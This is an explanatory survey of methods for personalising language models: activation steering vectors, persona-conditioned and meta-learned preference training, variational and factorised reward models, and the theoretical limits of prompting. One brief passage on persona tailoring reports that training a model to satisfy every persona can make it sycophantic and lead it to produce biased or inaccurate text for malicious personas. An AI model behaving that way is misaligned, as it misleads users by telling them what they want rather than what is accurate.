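Suppose activations had only two dimensions. If technical texts average $(2,1)$ and plain texts $(0,1)$, the direction is the difference, $(2,0)$. The second coordinate is the same in both sets, perhaps because all the texts are about heat pumps, so it cancels out. A strength of $\alpha = 0.5$ adds $(1,0)$ and turns an activation of $(0.5, 1)$ into $(1.5, 1)$. A strength of $-0.5$ turns it into $(-0.5, 1)$, away from technical writing. The later layers process the shifted activation as usual, and the system repeats the addition for each new token.

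Only what the two sets share cancels out, so if the technical texts are also longer, the direction will include length. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) addresses this with pairs of texts that have the same content but differ in one respect, such as figurative versus literal language. It computes a direction for each aspect of style and merges the directions. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average of several other styles from the target style and applies one strength setting across layers.

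The strength can't grow indefinitely. If $F$ is the function that the remaining layers compute, a small shift $\delta$ changes the output by

$$F(h+\delta) - F(h) = J\delta + O(\lVert\delta\rVert^2),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives at $h$. Doubling a small shift roughly doubles its effect, but for larger shifts the error term takes over. In practice, too much strength makes the text less fluent or distorts its content.

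### A direction for one person

Nobody has a set of texts labelled "like Ben" and "unlike Ben", but a system can produce one. StyleVector, a method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, takes each task $x_i$ that the user has already done, such as giving a paper a title, and has a general language model do it too. It then compares the activations for the user's text $y_i$ with those for the generic text $\hat y_i$:

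$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat y_i)\big].$$

Both texts respond to the same task, so much of the topic cancels out. The calculation takes two passes through the model per past text and requires no training.

Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector with Llama-2-7B on six writing tasks, comparing it with methods that retrieve two of the user's past texts and with an adapter trained for each user. For tweets, the overlap with the user's real text (ROUGE-L) rose from 0.251 without personalisation to 0.283 with StyleVector, compared with 0.257 for the better retrieval method and 0.234 for the adapter. For abstracts of scientific papers, it barely changed, from 0.2056 to 0.2060. Applying the vector with a negative strength lowered scores below those of the unpersonalised model, which is good evidence that the vector's direction is related to how the user writes.

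It may not be specific to that user, though. GPT-3.5 wrote the generic texts, so the difference includes whatever people in general do and GPT-3.5 doesn't. A person's texts also contain a lot that reflects the subject or convention and has little to do with taste. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to filter this out before computing the vector. For each token $h^t$ in one of the user's past texts, they measure how much the user's other texts $H^-$ help to predict it:

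$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p(h^t \mid C, H^-)}{p(h^t \mid C)},$$

where $C$ is the task, such as reviewing a particular film. Suppose "gem" has a 1% chance of appearing in a review when the model knows only the film, and a 3% chance when it has also read the user's other reviews. Then $\Delta_t = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, above the threshold of 1 used for reviews, and SteerX keeps the word. If "film" rises from 5% to 6%, its score is 0.18 and SteerX drops it. A language model turns the surviving words into a short description of the user's preferences, which SteerX uses alongside the original text to compute the style vector.

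The tests used Amazon film reviews and Reddit posts by the 100 users with the longest histories. Every personalised method had two relevant past texts in its prompt. The main measure was METEOR, a word-overlap score that also credits related word forms and synonyms. On reviews with Qwen3-8B, retrieval alone raised METEOR from 0.191 to 0.209, a style vector brought it to 0.210, and SteerX brought it to 0.214. On Reddit posts with Qwen3-14B, the SteerX style vector scored 0.215, slightly below retrieval alone at 0.222.

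SteerX did better with Context Steering, which compares the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the user's history and amplifies the difference. Adding SteerX raised Context Steering's METEOR score from 0.217 to 0.224 on reviews with the 8B model, and from 0.224 to 0.233 on Reddit posts with the 14B model. But Context Steering acts on the output scores, so it resembles the guided decoding of the previous section more than a shift inside the model. Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 57.8% over no personalisation in their best case. Most of that gain comes from BLEU, another overlap score, which nearly tripled from a very low 1.1.

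### Directions for one question

A single vector represents a user the same way whether they are writing a complaint or choosing a birthday present. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) instead builds a style vector for each cluster of examples. FleetPilot, a method by Du and colleagues, assembles a new direction for each question.

FleetPilot also changes what the two sets of activations have in common. For each past question and answer, it runs the model twice on the same pair, once with relevant parts of the user's own history in the prompt and once with another person's history. The difference in activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, shows how knowing the user changes the way the model processes that answer. Du and colleagues caution that the two histories may also differ in topic or length, so a direction may reflect more than preference.

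FleetPilot takes this difference at two points within a layer. The first comes after attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the second after the feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's vector separately. When a new question arrives, the system finds the most similar past interactions and averages their directions into $s_{\text{attn}}$ and $s_{\text{mlp}}$. It then computes

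$$\tilde u = u + \alpha\, s_{\text{attn}}, \qquad \tilde m = g(\tilde u) + \beta\, s_{\text{mlp}}, \qquad \tilde v = \tilde u + \tilde m,$$

where $u$ is the vector after attention, $g$ is the feed-forward network and $\tilde v$ goes on to the next layer. Retrieved text from the user's history stays in the prompt, so the model still has the facts.

Du and colleagues tested FleetPilot on writing headlines, writing abstracts and choosing web functions for a user, such as a product search with suitable settings. They sampled 200 users and tested on interactions that came after those used to build the vectors. Every method in the table except the first also had past examples in its prompt.

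| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Web functions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14.3 | 35.0 | 60.2% |
| Five past examples in the prompt | 16.7 | 37.7 | 83.3% |
| Adapter per user (OPPU) | 17.8 | 38.5 | 83.9% |
| Personalised reward model (SynthesizeMe) | 16.7 | 39.1 | 82.8% |
| One vector per user (StyleVector) | 16.9 | 37.9 | 81.4% |
| FleetPilot | 18.2 | 39.9 | 85.7% |

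The examples in the prompt account for most of the improvement, overwhelmingly so for web functions. Steering adds about two points. With a fixed vector per user, the model chose web functions less well than with examples alone, which supports choosing steering directions for each question.

Steering also did well with little data. With an average of about six past records per user, FleetPilot scored 39.2 on abstracts, compared with 37.6 for the adapter. Another steering method, PersonaVector, scored 39.1, so this advantage doesn't depend much on FleetPilot's design. FleetPilot stores less than a megabyte per user and took 6% to 16% longer to answer than the unsteered model.

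### Editing and training the shift

All these methods add a vector of fixed size, whatever the activation already is. Chameleon, by Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025), in *Personalize Your LLM*, makes the size depend on the activation. It starts with a few items from the user's history. A language model writes one description of the user and another of an impersonal assistant, then answers questions in both ways. From the activations for these synthetic answers, Chameleon finds a personal direction $\theta^P$ and a neutral direction $\theta^N$. It strengthens the first and removes the second:

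$$\hat x = x + \frac{\langle x, \theta^P\rangle}{\langle \theta^P, \theta^P\rangle}\theta^P, \qquad \hat x \leftarrow \hat x - \frac{\langle \hat x, \theta^N\rangle}{\langle \theta^N, \theta^N\rangle}\theta^N.$$

The first step doubles the part of the activation that lies along $\theta^P$. With $\theta^P = (1,0)$ and $\theta^N = (0,1)$, the activation $(3,2)$ becomes $(6,2)$ after the first step and $(6,0)$ after the second. The first step leaves an activation of $(0,2)$ unchanged, so Chameleon can amplify a personal component only where the model has already produced one.

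Zhang, Adila and colleagues tested it on three LaMP tasks: film tags, product ratings and tweets. With Mistral-7B, it reached 39.6% accuracy on film tags, compared with 19.8% for the ordinary model with the same history in its prompt and 30.7% for ALOE, a fine-tuned personalisation method. The ROUGE-1 score for tweets rose from 0.354 to 0.381. Although the method is meant to capture individuals, results improved when up to 100 users shared the same directions. Directions from one set of users also gave 36.3% accuracy on film tags for people with no history. The directions must therefore contain much that users have in common, possibly including how to do the task.

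In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the model's average activation for questions with a user's personal information added, and subtracted its average for the same questions without that information. The resulting vectors shared a clear common direction, with individual users spread out from it. On LaMP's tasks of writing paper titles and tweets, three or four dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation, but 95% took around 200.

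PerFit trains the shift in two stages to match this pattern. It first learns a shift from all users' data, then trains a further one for each user on top of it. The language model stays frozen. Each stage has the form

$$\phi(x) = x + R^{\top}(Wx + b - Rx),$$

where the rows of $R$ pick out a few directions in the activation space. $Rx$ gives the activation's current position along those directions and $Wx + b$ the position that training has found to work better. $R^{\top}$ converts the difference back into a full-size vector. In two dimensions with $R = (1,0)$, if the activation is $(2,1)$ and $Wx + b = 5$, the result is $(5,1)$. A different activation gives a different shift.

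The tests covered six LaMP tasks with Llama-2-7B and about 100 users with long histories. These are the results on four of them:

| Method | Film tags, accuracy | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | Tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four retrieved texts | – | 11.0 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| StyleVector | – | 10.4 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| One adapter for all users | 47.8% | 18.6 | 47.6 | 52.7 |
| Adapter per user (OPPU) | 60.0% | 19.1 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
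| PerFit | 63.0% | 20.7 | 52.1 | 52.5 |

PerFit matched or beat OPPU in most comparisons with 92.3% fewer parameters on average. The large improvement, however, is from untrained to trained methods, and on the writing tasks a single adapter shared by all users achieves most of it. Much of the training on those tasks teaches the model what a good title or tweet looks like in the dataset. Personal training mattered most for film tags, where PerFit's shared stage alone reached 46.6%.

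### The shared training objective

Wang and colleagues object that these methods still rely on one training objective for everyone. If post-training has left the model poor at technical explanations, Ben's vector points towards an ability the model no longer has.

The objection is weaker for User-LLM when the language model is trained too. User-LLM is trained to predict each user's own next choice or review, so it also learns from the choices of people with unusual tastes, even though most examples still come from common histories.

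The reply for steering is that the base model may already contain the directions it needs. A model pretrained on text by millions of people has to track how they write differently, because that helps it predict the next word. Du and colleagues suggest that steering works with so few examples because it reuses behavioural structure from pretraining instead of estimating new weights. StyleVector's gains without any training also support this explanation. Chameleon shows the limits of this reply, because it relies on the base model both to describe the user and to supply the component it amplifies. Zhang, Adila and colleagues acknowledge that Chameleon's success depends on how well the base model captures the user's preferences.

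Developers can also prepare the model for steering. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) work on assistants that decide when to offer help. They first train the model on simulated interactions with 1,000 varied personas, who have different preferences about things such as timing, tone and how much the assistant may do without asking. They then steer the model on the user's device, using simple feedback to adapt it to that person. In simulations this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 34 human participants reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted over several sessions.

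The preferences in all these experiments concern style, choice of products or films, and ways of helping. A model trained on campaign literature from every side probably has directions for contested opinions too. But a direction computed from the most partisan texts could easily produce a caricature, and a higher strength setting would exaggerate it further.

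## The case for changing the training objective

An assistant won't necessarily use what you tell it about yourself. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned model that told someone who doesn't drink to hire a bartender and gave ten ideas to someone who wanted a short list. The paper attributes these failures to the training data, which doesn't record why people preferred a response.

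This weakness is the main reason to change how developers train a model, because training can teach the model to answer the same question differently for different people.

Some changes to the training objective train the model to make better use of information about the user, and others make the reward depend on the user. GDPO and P-GRPO change how much each preference group counts in learning.

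### Mixing fixed objectives

Early methods began with a list of qualities that people might want in different amounts, such as helpfulness and humour. Training a separate model for every combination soon takes a lot of compute, because ten either-or preferences, such as short or long answers, give 1,024 combinations. *Personalized Soups* (2023) instead trains one model for each option, 20 in this example, and merges the relevant ones when someone uses the system.

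Merging means averaging the models' weights. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of model $i$ and $w_i$ for the share that the user gives to its objective, the merged model has the weights

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in a model trained for concision and 2.0 in a model trained for technical detail. For a user who wants 30% concision and 70% technical detail, the weight becomes $0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.7 \times 2.0 = 1.7$.

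Averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Rewarded Soups, which averages weights, and found it consistently worse than training a model for the exact mixture of rewards.

RiC needs only one language model. Reward models score every response in the training data for each quality, such as humour, and RiC adds the scores to the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the language model to produce each response from its question and scores. Poor responses are useful too, because the model learns from them what a low score means. Later, the model writes responses to prompts that ask for high scores, and RiC adds the better responses to the training data.

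When someone uses the model, a formula turns their preferences into target scores. With $N$ qualities, any quality with a share of at least $1/N$ gets the highest score found in the training data. A smaller share $w_i$ gets the target

$$R_i = R_i^{\min} + N w_i\,\big(R_i^{\max} - R_i^{\min}\big).$$

If Ben gives helpfulness 70% and humour 30%, the prompt specifies the maximum helpfulness score and a humour score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

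In a test with Llama-2 7B on five mixtures of two qualities, training a separate model for each mixture took 1,477 hours of processor time. Rewarded Soups took 623 hours and RiC took between 54 and 153, and RiC achieved better trade-offs than the other two methods. However, someone has to choose the qualities in advance and build a reward model for each, and Ana may not know what weight to give humour.

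### Training with inferred personas

Balepur and colleagues let people describe their needs in words instead. Preference data contains no such descriptions, or personas, so a large model, Llama-3.1 405B, infers them. It reads a question with two responses and describes someone who would prefer the first and someone who would prefer the second. In an example about a cake sale, the response that most people chose is direct, while the rejected one also covers packaging and might suit a more practical person. GPT-4o judged 91% of the model's personas accurate, meaning that someone who fitted the description would prefer the intended response. Human raters found the personas for rejected responses plausible too, but thought they applied to fewer people.

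Balepur and colleagues call the next step persona tailoring. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write the chosen response from the question and the matching persona. The best version's final training stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO loss has the same form as POPI's.

The main comparison was between a model trained with personas and a DPO model trained without them. Both had a persona in the prompt during the test, so the difference shows what training with personas adds to prompting. A judge model rated the persona-trained model as the better fit for the persona in 46% of cases and the other model in 27%, with the rest tied.

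The persona-trained model's lead was wider for unusual needs. On a set of assistant dialogues, it won by 41% to 34% when the personas came from chosen responses, and by 56% to 23% when they came from rejected ones. Ordinary preference training already favours what most people want, so a prompt has to change the model's behaviour more for someone with less common needs. This supports Wang and colleagues' objection to prompting.

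The size of the effect is uncertain, because the judge agreed with human ratings of personalisation only 62% of the time. Eight students also wrote 144 personas and rated the answers themselves. They found the persona-trained model clearly more personalised on one dataset and slightly more on the other. Neither model was fine-tuned on more than a few thousand examples. A commercial assistant has had far more training in following instructions, so it may gain less from training on personas.

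Persona tailoring can also make a model produce biased or inaccurate text, because the model learns to satisfy every persona, including irrelevant or malicious ones. Balepur and colleagues describe this as sycophancy and suggest teaching the model to ignore some personas.

### Practising on many users

A user who can't describe their preferences can still choose between responses. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to learn from such choices. Each training prompt contains a few choices by one user and a new question, and the model learns to favour the response that user chose. The next prompt may contain choices by someone with opposite tastes, so no single style of answer suits everyone and the model has to use the examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, because each user is a small learning problem and the model learns to solve such problems in general.

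If $C$ stands for the user's earlier choices, the preferred version of the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x, C)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x, C)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This loss, called IPO, sets a target for the gap between the two responses, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow to about 150 times its value in the original model.

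Few real people have recorded enough choices for this kind of training, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million with language models. For everyday questions, they created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. To get varied responses, they first had a model list different viewpoints. For example, someone asking how to cook a good meal might prefer a video, a recipe book or a cooking class. Vague personas led to contradictions, such as a preference for vegan cakes in one comparison and steakhouses in another, so GPT-4o added details to each persona until the description settled the choices. This reduced the uncertainty about a persona's choice from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where 0.69 represents a coin toss.

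A model trained with FSPO can also write a description of the user before it answers. During training, it learns to prefer descriptions closer to the true persona. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answers to those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| RiC | 53.3% |
| A few past choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Variational Preference Learning, by Poddar and colleagues | 67.3% |
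| IPO training alone | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a persona first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

The last row casts doubt on the claim that training teaches a model to use information about people. The original model, without this training, matched the best version of FSPO when given an accurate persona. In this test, FSPO mainly taught the model to work out who the user was. The true persona was also an unusually good prompt, because GPT-4o had refined it until it determined the user's choices. If Ben can describe himself well in a sentence, he may gain little from FSPO, while Ana, who has never put her preferences into words, could gain more.

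IPO training alone also beat the original model in 72% of comparisons. Much of FSPO's advantage over that model may therefore come from generally better answers, with the user's own choices adding about ten points.

Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO on 50 people from an online panel, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person first made some choices, which went into FSPO's prompt, and then compared pairs of answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the varied synthetic responses 72% of the time. This is good evidence that training on synthetic users carries over to real ones. It doesn't show whether FSPO beats a good prompt, because neither alternative had any information about the participant. Singh and colleagues also used only harmless questions of the kind a recommender system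 might handle, and deliberately left out values and politics.

### Inferring a hidden preference

FSPO puts the user's choices in the prompt as text. Variational Preference Learning (VPL; Poddar et al., 2024) condenses them into a vector and makes the reward depend on it.

Suppose Ben has compared a few pairs of responses. A language model turns each response, together with its question, into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors in each pair, and an attention layer combines the pairs. This encoder outputs a mean and a spread for $z$, the hidden variable that stands for Ben's preferences. A large spread means his choices leave much about his preferences uncertain. The system draws a value of $z$ from this distribution, and the reward model uses it to give each new response $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y,z)$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into $P(y_c \succ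 y_r \mid x, z)$, the probability that Ben chooses $y_c$ over $y_r$.

Ideally, training would average this probability over every possible $z$, but that takes too much computation. VPL minimises an upper bound on the ideal loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x, z)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid C)$ is the encoder's distribution over $z$ given the choices $C$, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, called the prior, that represents a user the system has no information about. The first term is low when $z$ helps to predict what the user chooses. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, so minimising it discourages large shifts based on only a few choices.

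These two terms can work against each other. If $z$ has one dimension and the prior is a standard normal distribution, an estimate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ has a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$. The penalty is zero if the encoder returns the prior for every user, and 0.82 if it returns an estimate with $\mu = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. Predicting a choice perfectly instead of guessing at random lowers the prediction loss by only $\log 2$, or 0.69. Unless developers give the penalty a smaller weight, the encoder may do better by treating all users alike.

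This failure is called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found it in VPL by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. In a collapsed model, the encoder gave the real and imaginary users almost the same vector, and the reward model ignored it. The paper bases its remedy on the same reversal. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a more basic problem in two simulated control tasks, where VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down.

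Even a reward model that works can cause problems during reinforcement learning. If one user's scores range up to 100 and another's only up to 1, training will concentrate on the first user. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer this response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They then train the policy with many values of $z$ drawn from the prior. For a new user, the encoder infers $z$ from a few choices, and the policy uses it without further training.

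The full VPL process was tested on simulated robots, which had to reach or tidy things according to a user's wishes. The language experiments trained only the reward model. One dataset had two simulated users, one judging responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty. With Llama-2 7B, VPL predicted 76% of their choices, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. With four such users and the smaller GPT-2, VPL predicted 61% and the standard model 53%. VPL kept an advantage even when a quarter of the user's answers were wrong.

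These conditions suited the method. Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed, so a shared reward could hardly do better than chance. At the time, they had no large dataset of choices by people with differing views. They also assumed that a new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and hoped that later methods could learn from ordinary conversation.

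Later work has moved in that direction. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) applied personalised training to the language model itself. Its method, Personalized-RLHF, trains a small user model together with the language model, using a version of DPO that takes the user into account. The method uses a written description of the user where one exists and otherwise infers preferences from the user's feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains a model on real conversations, using both the person's long-term history and their reaction to each answer.

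### Rewards built from shared components

VPL's vector can affect the reward in any way that the network learns. A simpler approach assumes that everyone judges responses by the same few features and differs only in how much each feature matters. In PReF, a method from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, user $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^{\top}\phi(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y),$$

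where $\phi(x,y)$ lists the response's features and $\lambda_i$ the user's weights.

Suppose the two features are technical detail and concision. A technical answer about heat pumps has the features $(0.9, 0.3)$ and a short one has $(0.4, 0.9)$. Ben's weights are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and Ana's are $(0.2, 0.8)$.

| | Technical answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$ | $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.50$ |
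| Ana | $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$ | $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.80$ |

The same two features rank the answers in opposite orders. The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. For Ben, the technical answer scores 0.28 higher, so he would pick it 57% of the time, but weights of $(8, 2)$ would raise this to 94%. PReF can therefore distinguish someone with firm preferences from someone who hardly cares.

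PReF learns its features from users' choices, so nobody has to name them beforehand. It starts with a table of which response each user chose from the pairs they were shown. It breaks the table down into a few underlying patterns, uses these as first guesses for the features and weights, and then adjusts both to predict the choices better. In a test with simulated users, GPT-4 labelled some of the resulting features as formality and conciseness, two of the traits that Shenfeld and colleagues had built into the simulation.

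For a new user, PReF keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. About six features are usually enough. The user compares the pairs for which plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions, and fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The language model also stays fixed. PReF's reward guides the model's output at test time, through methods such as best-of-$N$ selection, so the training prepares the system for a test-time method.

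Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which PReF learned their weights. They then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones on 15 more questions. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features came entirely from simulated users, so here too, training on synthetic data carried over to real people. As in the FSPO study, the volunteers didn't see answers from a model that had been given a prompt about them.

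A separate experiment did compare PReF with prompting, using the PRISM participants' own written instructions as prompts. Answers that used these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. People's choices can evidently reveal preferences that their own instructions leave out. But PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of responses, and PRISM's participants had each seen different ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the missing choices, and a language model also judged the results. The results may therefore partly reflect PReF's ability to predict simulated people's preferences.

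Results on recorded human choices are more modest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called VRF. Like VPL, VRF represents a user as a distribution instead of a single point. It compares this distribution with those of several shared components and gives the closest components the most weight. When the components' predictions for a pair differ, the training loss treats the overall prediction as less certain.

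The table shows how accurately several reward models predict the choices of new users. PersonalLLM uses simulated users, here in its most varied setting, and TL;DR contains human choices between summaries. PAL represents each user as a point and scores responses higher the closer they are to it. *LoRe* (2025) builds rewards from shared components, as PReF does.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
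|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

The best personalised reward beat the shared one by at most two points on both sets of human choices, and VPL did worse than the shared reward everywhere. PReF, which did well in its own tests, reached 94% on PersonalLLM for users it had seen in training but only 81% for new ones. PRISM participants averaged fewer than six conversations each, so a personalised model has little to learn from and can easily mistake noise for a user's preferences. VRF's lead over PAL on PRISM was largest when it had only one choice to work from, which suggests that drawing on other users' data helps most when data is scarce.

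### What a new user still has to supply

Most of these methods need information about the user after training has finished.

| Method | What training produces | What a new user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | One model per preference | A share for each preference |
| RiC | A model that responds to target scores | A share for each quality |
| Persona tailoring | A model that responds to personas | A written persona |
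| FSPO | A model that responds to past choices | A few choices |
| VPL | A reward model and encoder | Two to eight survey answers |
| PReF | Shared reward components | Ten to twenty choices |

RiC, persona tailoring and FSPO put this information in the prompt, so they complement prompting. But a few choices carry limited information. Eight choices, each between two responses, can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, and probably far fewer when some questions overlap.

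Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, collect this information during use, because a new user has no history to train an adapter on. Their method writes two answers to each question. One follows the current estimate of the user's taste, and the other also explores word choices for which that estimate is uncertain. The user picks the better answer, and a small reward network learns from the choice while the language model stays fixed. This requires no training beforehand, but the user has to read two answers each time until the network has learned enough.

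## Can a model adopt any perspective it is asked to?

In the FSPO experiment, the original model did as well as the best trained one when its prompt included an accurate persona. Results like this support the premise of prompt-based steering, that the model already contains the perspective and the right prompt can bring it out. The premise rests on pretraining, in which a model predicts text better if it can infer who is writing. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a widely discussed version of this view, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A prompt asking for a conservative pensioner's views should then bring out another of those characters.

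The premise can fail if pretraining never covered the perspective. It can also fail if post-training has made the perspective hard to reach.

### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about where a text comes from. Suppose every training text has a source $\tau$, which might be an author, a genre or a task. A model that doesn't know the source predicts best if it works out the likely sources from the text so far and averages their predictions:

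$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau.$$

Here $x_{<n}$ is the text so far, $x_n$ is the next token, and $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ is the probability of each source $\tau$ given that text, according to Bayes's rule. Training that minimises prediction errors over many sources pushes the network towards this calculation, without anyone programming it in.

On this account, a prompt supplies the beginning of the text, which makes some sources more probable than others. If the target is a single source that pretraining covered, a long enough prompt can raise that source's probability almost to 1, and the model then predicts as well as a model specialised in that source. But a prompt can't raise the probability of a source that started at zero, so if the target behaves unlike anything in pretraining, the developer has to change the model's weights. The developer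 may also have to change them when the target is a mixture of sources, even if pretraining covered each one.

Genewein and colleagues demonstrate the problem with mixtures by training small networks on coin flips. Each training sequence came from a different coin, whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal predictor for such coins gives heads a probability of

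$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The model starts by predicting heads with probability 50%. If the prompt contains one head and seven tails, it predicts heads with probability 2/10, or 20%. A longer prompt in which a fifth of the flips are heads makes it more confident that the coin lands heads 20% of the time.

Now suppose the target is a bag with equal numbers of 20% and 80% coins. The ideal predictor for this bag also starts at 50%, but after eight heads and two tails it assigns almost all the probability to the 80% coin and predicts heads with probability 80%. The network trained on every kind of coin predicts 75%, because it still gives weight to 60% and 70% coins.

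No sequence of flips in the prompt corrects this. A prompt of mostly heads would improve the predictions for the 80% coins but worsen them for the others. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the network would treat the coin as fair, and after the same eight heads and two tails it would give heads a probability of only 53%. After $k$ heads and $n-k$ tails, the network's probability for a coin with bias $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^k(1-\tau)^{n-k}$. This curve has a single peak, at $k/n$, but the distribution of biases in the bag has two.

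A divided population resembles the bag. If half of a group strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, a simulated member should be equally likely to take either side, and should then keep that position in later answers. A prompt that turns the model into a moderate also produces the correct 50% on the first question, but almost nobody in the group is a moderate.

The proof depends on the pretraining data. If every training coin had landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, a balanced prompt would have left both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also construct predictors that treat the prompt as a program specifying the mixture, although they consider these constructions artificial and unlike how companies pretrain large models. Still, a prompt can describe the mixture to a language model in words, such as "half of these coins land heads 20% of the time and half 80%",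 and the model's training text includes statistics exercises and opinion polls. We therefore need experiments to find out whether such a description can produce the right mixture in a language model.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit for prompts made of words. For some lists of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers in response to prompts of manageable length. There are about $10^{301}$ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but only $10^{250}$ prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so most sets of answers have no 50-token prompt that produces them. Real opinions are far less arbitrary. Someone's view on taxes helps predict their view on welfare, which is why a single word like "conservative" can steer a model.

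Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a perspective, because a better prompt may exist.

### Prefixes that are not words

Developers can also train a soft prompt, made of vectors instead of words, while the weights stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues tried every prompt of six flips for the 20% coin, and none made the network predict optimally. Under the formula, six tails give a prediction of 12.5% and five tails with one head give 25%, so none gives 20%. Six trained vectors did make the network predict optimally, because they put its activations into states that no sequence of flips produces. The predictions stayed nearly optimal for 200 flips, although the training had used only 50.

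For the bag of two coins, learned vectors improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Training all the weights or training an adapter did make them optimal.

The Bayesian account doesn't fully explain learned vectors. On a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about coins, a soft prompt produced predictions for the bag that were surprisingly close to ideal, although they got worse after 50 flips. Vectors can evidently do more than select among sources the network has already learned, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more. Their networks had one main layer and a vocabulary of two symbols, so the results show what can go wrong in principle but are little guide to how often it does in a large language model.

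### Eliciting a skill and overriding a prior

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. A few translated sentences show that the task is translation, which the model can already do, and each sentence has a fairly definite right answer. When the examples are one person's survey answers, they give the model information it didn't have. To predict that person's next answer, it has to adjust its default response by as much as the evidence justifies. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability in-context steerability.

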